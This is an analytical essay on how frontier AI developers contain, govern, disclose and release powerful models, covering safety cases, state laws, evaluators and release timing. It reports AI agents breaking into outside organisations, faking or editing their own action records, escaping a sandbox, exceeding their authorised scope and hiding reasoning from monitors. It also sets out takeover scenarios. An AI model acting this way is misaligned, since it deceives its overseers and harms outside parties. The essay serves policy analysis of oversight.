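In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law.

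In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a proposal for legislation that would make every developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait. In the earlier example of a model that makes research 20 per cent faster, a 60 to 90 day wait would delay research by 10 to 15 days. Amodei still rejects a complete halt because he wants the benefits of AI, believes companies can build it safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

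OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit in his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence" on 22 November. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The level would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, if the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (the last being that of token *N*), then

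perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit shared by all developers would be a minimum perplexity that no developer could go below until it met the milestone.

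A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so Pachocki would use other measurements as well. He did not suggest an initial limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so nobody can yet estimate what his plan would cost. Altman supported the plan and wanted developers to agree on how to test one another's safety cases, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated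 use.

A waiting period tends to preserve the existing order among competitors, while a fixed limit sets the leader back most. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both have to wait 60 days with each new model, the gap stays roughly the same. Under a fixed limit, the leader reaches the limit first and stops, and the other company catches up unless the leader meets the milestone within three months.

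This bears on a common objection to Amodei's proposals, that they would favor the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that the company calling for a slowdown is in the lead. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam likewise warns that large developers would write the rules and shut others out. A waiting period invites this objection more than a fixed limit does, although it would burden only companies at or near the frontier.

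Either plan would fail if companies could cheat unnoticed. The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. Satellites can count missiles, but outsiders can't tell whether a data centre is training its own successor or answering recipe questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this by working inside the companies. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because protecting trade secrets makes such access "expensive and annoying". He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, which would make the rivalry between American companies the harder problem.

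### A breach costs time too

Weak containment can also cause disruption, as it did with OpenAI's summer pauses. Spending more on monitoring beforehand might have prevented them, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised the alarm in time.

The time saved would not by itself justify monitoring everything, though. A 17 per cent loss of work over a year is almost nine weeks, so universal monitoring would have to prevent more than four two-week stoppages a year to save more time than it used. Monitoring only the riskiest work would take far less time. If hacking tests made up 5 per cent of a company's inference, monitoring them at the same rate would reduce its total work by about 1 per cent, or half a week a year. The July attack came from tests of this kind, which OpenAI had left out of its monitoring.

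The loss of trust is harder to see. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. This evidently did not deter investors, because less than four months later the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record. Legislators may be less forgiving, and Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI development.

The largest costs of weak containment may fall on people outside the company. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the July attack, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability for this forecast. But if such an attack would cost $100 billion, reducing its likelihood by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion on average. Most of that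 benefit would go to the people whose computers stayed safe, so a developer that considers only the weeks it loses to containment will spend too little on it.

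## Who decides to widen access, and what must they disclose?

The company that built a model decides when its staff may use it. California, New York and the European Union regulate developers of powerful models, but none requires a regulator's approval before employees use one. The company's own policies and a few legal duties to report determine what outsiders learn about the decision.

### Who decides inside the companies

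At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capabilities. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

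In August 2026 OpenAI promised to extend the framework to cover training and deployment together. Safety reviews now come before each new stage of access, but OpenAI wrote in November only that the advisory group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear who has final authority when the group isn't involved.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It applies to models that the company has released and, "in some cases", models that only its staff use. For the internal models, it covers the risk that a model gets around the people and software overseeing it. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use. It must then record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning.

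The formal arrangement largely leaves open who makes the everyday decisions. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that many security decisions fell to the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. Months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. An advisory group can help in such a conflict only if someone consults it.

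At Anthropic, research leaders reviewed the recommendation to give staff access to Mythos Preview. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic's policy in 2025 also provided for escalating high-risk cases to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, covers staff use partly through a duty to publish. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant additional risks, including, at a minimum, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reporting rule doesn't set a test that a model must pass before employees can use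 it.

Google DeepMind divides the responsibility among several councils. Under its 2025 policy, when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council had to approve a response plan. Google's April 2026 framework covers high-risk use by staff as well as release.

### A safety case for a training run

The written justification in OpenAI's legal framework resembles a small safety case. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers and suggested that they could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

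OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to models still in training. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes in detail what the documentation would have to cover.

The team has to show that training isn't teaching the model to misbehave. People and AI agents review the training tasks and repair those that a model could pass by cheating. Graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment, but they can't see the model's written reasoning. The team also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets limits beyond which the work cannot proceed, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

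For containment, the team uses snapshots from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes and every service the model could touch during training. It also keeps records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. This would stop an agent from editing a record later, but not from faking the output of a command before the system saved it, as some agents did in July.

Monitors have to catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

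Test results alone don't make a safety case, which must also explain why the results support its conclusion. Suppose a team claims that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company. It might argue that the model rarely tries to leave its sandbox, that the sandbox would stop most attempts, and that a monitor would catch the rest in time. Behavioural tests support the first claim only if the model acts the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Once someone adds a new service or trains a more capable snapshot, the results of an earlier attack exercise no longer show that the sandbox is strong.

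Under OpenAI's guidelines, if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, it triggers a plan to pause every affected run. In June, by contrast, the hacking tests continued after agents took administrator control of the package store in OpenAI's research environment.

Before a run can proceed, another member of staff looks for holes in the safety case, separately assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research. Any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

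The guidelines also cover what happens after a serious incident. To find the cause, researchers might repeat part of the training without one set of tasks and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. They might also rerun the model many times from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. Employees could ask for the raw records. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ended.

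OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. The July attack came from tests of hacking ability, so a rule that covers only training runs would not have required a safety case for those tests. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

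The main objection is that a safety case covers only the dangers someone has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about this reliance on lists and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also thinks an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a barrier stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Otherwise, a company might record a near miss as a success for its safeguards. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because the leaders in OpenAI's plan all come from one level of management.

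OpenAI concedes much of the objection. It calls safety cases an aspiration, and says the complexity that comes with each new level of ability makes it hard for them to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. A model in training also keeps changing, so an argument about last week's snapshot may not hold for this week's. In thezvi's view, the full set of guidelines would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

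So an approved safety case is weak evidence that a very capable model is safe, but it is still worth having because it makes the team write down its assumptions, which gives critics specific claims to challenge.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic" risk, meaning risk that could spread widely through society. Developers can use its Code of Practice to show that they comply.

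| Law | What triggers the main duties | What the developer reports | To whom, and when | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | The summaries and incident reports; sensitive details in published documents |
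| New York, RAISE Act | Similar conditions | Similar summaries; safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services; incidents within 72 hours | Sensitive details in published documents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | A model report on risks and safeguards; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, around release and in later updates; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Most of the model report, since any public version can be a summary |

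SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they give outsiders access to it, so staff can use the model for months while the public sees nothing about it and the state receives only a confidential summary.

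The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July attack caused no known injuries, so whether California's law required a report would depend partly on whether the agents' tampering with their own records counts as this kind of deception.

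European law is less clear about models that stay in-house. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but its introductory text says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The code calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the model report is due only on release. The AI Office might therefore get no report on an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2, while California would get a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use.

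OpenAI says it will reassess whether a European report needs updating if further training materially changes a model's abilities, if new internal connections materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will in any case decide every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. When releases come this fast, the last exception could apply often, though each successor needs its own report.

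These reports all come from the developer. A regulator who receives a three-page summary can't tell what it leaves out of the full assessment. Illinois has added an audit law, and an auditor could compare the summary with the full assessment if the company hands over the records behind its claims.

### Did Anthropic owe a report on Mythos Preview?

A company's published promise can still leave room for dispute. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably broke its own reporting rule in the spring of 2026.

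When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, version 3.0 of its policy required it to publish a discussion of the model's effect on that report. The same requirement applied when staff used a model that posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". In that case, Anthropic had to publish the discussion within 30 days of determining that the model posed such risks.

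Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview. By then, staff had been using the model for 42 days and some launch partners for several weeks. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

The post treats any release outside the company as a public deployment, so the discussion was due when the first partners got access. Anthropic's own system card gives this reading some support, because it cites the public-deployment rule to explain why the company was publishing a risk update. The general public couldn't use the model in April either. If partner access counted as public in April, there is no principled reason, according to the post, why it shouldn't have counted a few weeks earlier, especially since the first partners run much of the internet.

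A commenter takes the phrase in its more ordinary sense, that a member of the public can get access. On this reading, Mythos Preview never had a public deployment, so the rule never applied. The passage in the system card could be left over from an earlier card, or from when Anthropic still planned a general release. Other commenters reply that the policy would then not cover a limited release to outsiders, and that Anthropic shouldn't benefit from its own vague wording.

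The ordinary meaning fits the two words better, but Anthropic's explanation in the system card supports the stricter reading. Because the policy doesn't define the words, neither reading is conclusively right.

The rule for staff use is even harder to apply, because the policy didn't say when Anthropic had to determine whether a model posed significant extra risks. If the company had determined on 24 February that this model did, the discussion would have been due by about 25 March. But a model could be in daily use for months before Anthropic made the determination that set the deadline.

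It is also unclear whether the model qualified. Anthropic called its misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". An increase from a tiny starting point might be significant in relative terms and still leave a small risk. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, whose answer was that Mythos Preview should have qualified. The author was less sure. On 2 April Anthropic changed the wording to compare a model with those in earlier Risk Reports, but the earliest possible deadline had already passed.

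The author doubts that the lapse, if it was one, had much effect on the danger from the model, but worries that a company which struggles to follow a simple checklist may do worse with harder judgements under time pressure. The author suggests defining public deployment in a way that outsiders can apply, and deciding how risky a model is before staff start to use it. The second change would matter more for containment, because Anthropic admits it did not know how risky Mythos Preview was when it first gave staff access.

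### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Early company policies mostly left outside oversight to be explored later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers had set conditions for halting work and said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators Amodei had proposed, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

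OpenAI was still finalising its contracts on 9 October, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In November it named the four organisations that would take part. With access during training, these organisations could find a problem before staff get access to a model.

An evaluator who finds a problem may not have the power to stop the work. OpenAI's September guidelines give vetoes to senior employees, while auditors get enough access to check whether the safety case is valid. The effect of an evaluator's warning therefore depends on whether the company is willing to act on it or the evaluator is free to publish it.

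Evaluators also need employees who will explain what the records mean. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before it announced that the contracts were nearly ready. One had co-led its safety cases programme, and another had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

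Outsiders can't tell from these statements what happened. But if employees become more cautious, the embedded evaluators and the internal dissent reports will be less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported.

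The accord could still help directors learn about problems, because an auditor who reports to a board committee can tell them what managers have left out. The public learns much less unless the companies publish what their auditors find.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. Common standards would let auditors measure a company against something other than its own policy. OpenAI's leaders want such standards to include limits like those Pachocki proposed, the Greek technology site InfoCom reports. They do not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

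Florida's attorney general has asked a court to take the decision away from the company, through an emergency order that would halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards. OpenAI responded that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

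## Is a model safer kept inside the company?

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release certain internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

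Some of these people think researchers can still solve the problem of control, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option is to keep future frontier models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes how outsiders might then get only narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model.

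Much of the Axios report can't be checked. The claim that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" to satisfy monitors, comes from unnamed people. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios includes no executive's response to the employees' fear that profit will come before safety. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), from a Hungarian business site, adds that there are no comparable measurements, so readers can't tell how much control has worsened or under what conditions the safeguards failed.

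On-the-record sources support part of the story. OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than its predecessor did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Portfolio. His personal estimate concerns AI in general and doesn't show that any particular model is unsafe. There is good evidence that a serious debate is under way, but much less about the models themselves.

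### Who got the restricted models

By September, both companies were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Google did the same at the end of that month. The reasons for holding models back varied.

| Model | Who got access | Why the developer held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | A small number of partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft | Its hacking skills; partners were to use it for defence |
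| Astra's strongest cyber functions, September | A small group of testers | The functions could help attackers as well as defenders |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Vetted cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government | Google feared that hackers would misuse it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No public release | OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns |

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 as a compromise. The Next Web describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, the version without those guardrails, posed too great a cyber risk to release to the public.

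OpenAI split Astra in a similar way, keeping the model's strongest security functions from most customers. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that these functions would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses, but could also make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. Google told the public less about Argon. It was withholding the model "for now", according to an AFP report in Digital Journal.

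Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Restricting the first three models kept them away from people who might misuse them. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the worry was the model's own conduct, and a model can overstep its limits just as easily when the user is an employee. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because in the same week it paused tool use inside the company with its most capable models, presumably including this one.

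### What holding back achieves

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can try to misuse a model. That matters because refusals are imperfect. Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each new attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who made ten attempts would get at least one answer with a probability of

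1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The 59 per cent figure is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and separate software looks for people who make them. Still, persistence helps an attacker a good deal, and a developer can vet a few dozen organisations far more thoroughly than millions of customers.

Defenders also gain time. Mythos Preview's partners had at least nine weeks, from 7 April to 9 June, to look for flaws before Fable 5 came out. The head start helps only if they fix what they find and their customers install the fixes. It also ends when a rival releases a model of similar ability, which among the leading American developers usually takes a few months at most.

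If something goes wrong, a company can also withdraw access from partners or the public, but it can't recover what users have already taken, such as a working exploit or a large collection of answers that a rival can use to train its own model. The company loses less in this way when fewer people have had access.

Amodei also argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers start to demand it elsewhere, which he calls a "Race to the Top". According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he defended this strategy by citing the four months that Anthropic held Mythos back. OpenAI and Google did restrict their own models later in the year, but they had their own hacking risks to consider and the US government was pressing for limits, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

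### The danger may come earlier

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the fullest case against holding models back. It starts from a simplified account of how an AI system might one day seize control:

1. A company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
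2. The company releases the successor. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so. If not, it goes to work on research, and the cycle starts again.

The disaster in this account follows a public release, but the author thinks a safety check just before release would come too late. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it, and that model was already at work inside the company. Even if testers had doubts about the finished successor, it might behave well until the tests were over, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding what to do with it. The company would want to use it and would fear being overtaken. The model could also escape, or someone could steal it.

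In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By that December, company and government leaders defer to the successor, though people do not die until 2030. The scenario illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The argument depends on models taking over nearly all AI research, and on one model passing harmful goals to the next without anyone noticing. Anthropic has found no hidden goals of that kind in Mythos Preview, though it uses the model in research.

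The author does not consider Mythos itself a significant risk of global catastrophe, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The author also tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. A reader commenting on the post guesses that models inside the company pose a much greater risk of takeover than released ones. If so, release is an even worse point at which to check a model.

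### Who holds the strongest systems?

An AI system could also help a few people seize power. If a company's leaders secretly trained a model to serve them, the early steps would look much like those of a misaligned model, and the public would have as little warning. METR and Stix and colleagues had raised this danger earlier. AI Futures Notes concludes that public release reduces any one group's advantage by spreading advanced abilities among many people.

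Releasing the model would also give outsiders better tools for understanding what is happening, negotiating agreements and doing safety research. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI research is accelerating. Public models are months behind, which contributes to the lack of effective action.

The author guesses that a limited release to partners misses most of these benefits. This is plausible, since Mythos Preview's partners included some of the largest technology companies in the world. Early access for governments doesn't spread power very widely either. In June, according to the Center for AI Safety, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. That lets officials examine a model early, but universities, small firms and most other countries still have to wait.

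However, a public release narrows the gap between the company and everyone else without closing it. The developer keeps the weights and the version without safeguards, and it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Customers get a restricted version and pay for each use.

Public release also helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The author considers this plausibly the biggest drawback, because it speeds up AI development and shortens the leading developer's advantage. People who worry about concentrated power may welcome a shorter lead, but it gives the leader less time for safety work. Developers could reduce this conflict by blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun to attempt.

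### Release first, research later

A post on AI Futures Notes proposes that models able to fully or nearly automate AI research be released to the public before their developers use them for that research, the reverse of the usual order. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, commented on a draft, but the post attributes its views to its author alone.

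On 2 December, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, turned the idea into a proposed rule in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). A developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Anthropic, for example, could not have used Mythos for AI research until Fable had been out for 90 days. Patel accepts that a company should add safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks before release, and that the public version might even refuse to help with frontier research.

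The rule would change a company's schedule a good deal, since Anthropic's wait before such research is only 14 days. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this more broadly, as a pause on the general release of new advanced models.

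If a model finishes training on day 0 and reaches the public on day 60, Anthropic's rule would allow research on its successor to begin on day 14, 46 days before the public release. Amodei's proposed law would allow that research between day 60 and day 90, whether or not the company had released anything. Patel's rule would allow it on day 150. Anthropic's rule leaves the public's wait open-ended, so if the release took longer, researchers could still start on day 14, and the gap that AI Futures Notes warns about could widen.

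Patel expects the gap to grow. A public release takes work that contributes nothing to AI research, such as building misuse filters, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners and dealing with lawyers. New models may also become unpopular if they take people's jobs. The leading company might also expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. These are guesses about incentives, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently depend on sales, which gives them a reason to keep releasing models.

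Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a research wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, if the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The company's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay it by only two or three days, since other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown than any of them. The comparison is still useful, because delaying public release alone does not slow research inside the company.

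### Does a model unfit for the public have to be unfit for research?

Patel thinks that a company that doesn't trust its model enough to let strangers use it should trust it even less to build the next model. Patel compares such a company to someone who decides that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. Patel also claims that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

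This argument is right about GPT-6.1 Astra, because giving a model that doesn't stay within its authorised scope access to training code is worse than releasing it to customers in a restricted form. The argument is less convincing for Mythos Preview or Argon, which their developers withheld mainly because malicious people might misuse them. An obedient model that will explain an attack to anyone who asks is dangerous in public, but it may be a good research assistant for trustworthy staff. Monitors also have different jobs inside and outside the company, so one that misses a disguised question about a virus might still be good at spotting tampered training data, or the reverse.

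So the reason for holding a model back matters. The following table compares four orders of access by the risks they affect.

| Order of access | Risks it reduces most | Risks it leaves or increases |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only, with no limit on research | Misuse by outsiders | Sabotage of successors; misuse by insiders; power in few hands |
| Staff and vetted partners, then the public | Misuse by outsiders, while partners repair flaws | The same internal risks; an advantage for the partners |
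| Public release, then research on successors | Early sabotage of successors; a hidden gap in ability | Misuse by outsiders; faster research at rival companies |
| Neither release nor research until the model passes checks for both | Misuse by outsiders; sabotage of successors | Theft of the stored weights; lost benefits; rivals moving ahead |

AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. The author is unsure about one to five years, because gradual releases teach society what models can do and equip more defenders. If public models stayed far behind internal ones and then suddenly caught up, people would be poorly prepared for the jump in ability. Biological weapons may justify more caution than hacking, since they are harder to defend against. But blocking biological requests also harms defenders less than blocking hacking requests,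 which weakens the case for withholding the whole model.

### Would public use reveal faults that staff miss?

Customers are likely to expose a rare fault sooner than employees because together they give the model more tasks. A fault that occurs in 2 out of every million tasks will probably show up within 1.5 million tasks. At 50 tasks each per day, 2,000 employees would take 15 days to reach that total, while a million customers with five each would take about seven hours. Customers would also bring odd requests, unfamiliar software and determined attempts at jailbreaking, which employees have less reason to try.

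But a customer may not notice that an agent has exceeded its permissions, or may not bother to report it. Few customers would also give a model the work where sabotage would matter most, such as preparing a successor's training data or reviewing a sandbox's code. The outside pilots of Mythos Preview, for instance, did not reveal the serious incidents that staff use did.

The July attack is also poor evidence for public testing. In a blog post quoted by Axios, OpenAI said later tests led it to believe that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on public sale, but customers used it under much safer conditions, so their experience could reveal little about how it would behave in a research cluster with the filters off.

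AI Futures Notes concedes that internal use may help a company assess a model's alignment, but would prefer the model to be used first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. This doesn't require a public release, because employees could start with translation, customer support or ordinary office work, where monitors can still record everything. The case for public release is stronger when the aim is to find weaknesses in misuse safeguards or to show outsiders what the technology can do.

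### Disclosure in place of release

A developer could tell outsiders about a model without letting them use it. Amodei proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. It would also let the government block internal use as well as release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power despite expecting bitter disputes over individual decisions, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh its own risks and benefits. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses that take place out of public view.

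Current practice falls well short of that. Transformer reports that OpenAI revealed at least ten weeks late that its long-running model had escaped a sandbox to publish a contest entry. In the meantime, the company had publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour. In California, a single science adviser in the state's emergency office is responsible for reviewing the confidential reports on internal use.

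thezvi values the risk reports that companies publish, which often contain embarrassing and alarming facts. But he doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. Embedded evaluators could check the reports against what happens inside, provided the companies give them the access they promised. Employees could fill some of the remaining gaps. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK.

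Disclosure can work quite well for showing outsiders what an unreleased model is able to do. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line without access to the model. To judge whether the model would misuse a password, however, they need incident records and independent tests.

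If the company kept good records and evaluators were free to publish, outsiders could learn most of what they need to know about a model's risks while it stayed inside the company, and attackers would gain little. But outsiders still couldn't use the model. Hospitals couldn't repair their software with it, and a government that knew about it would still lack a model as strong.
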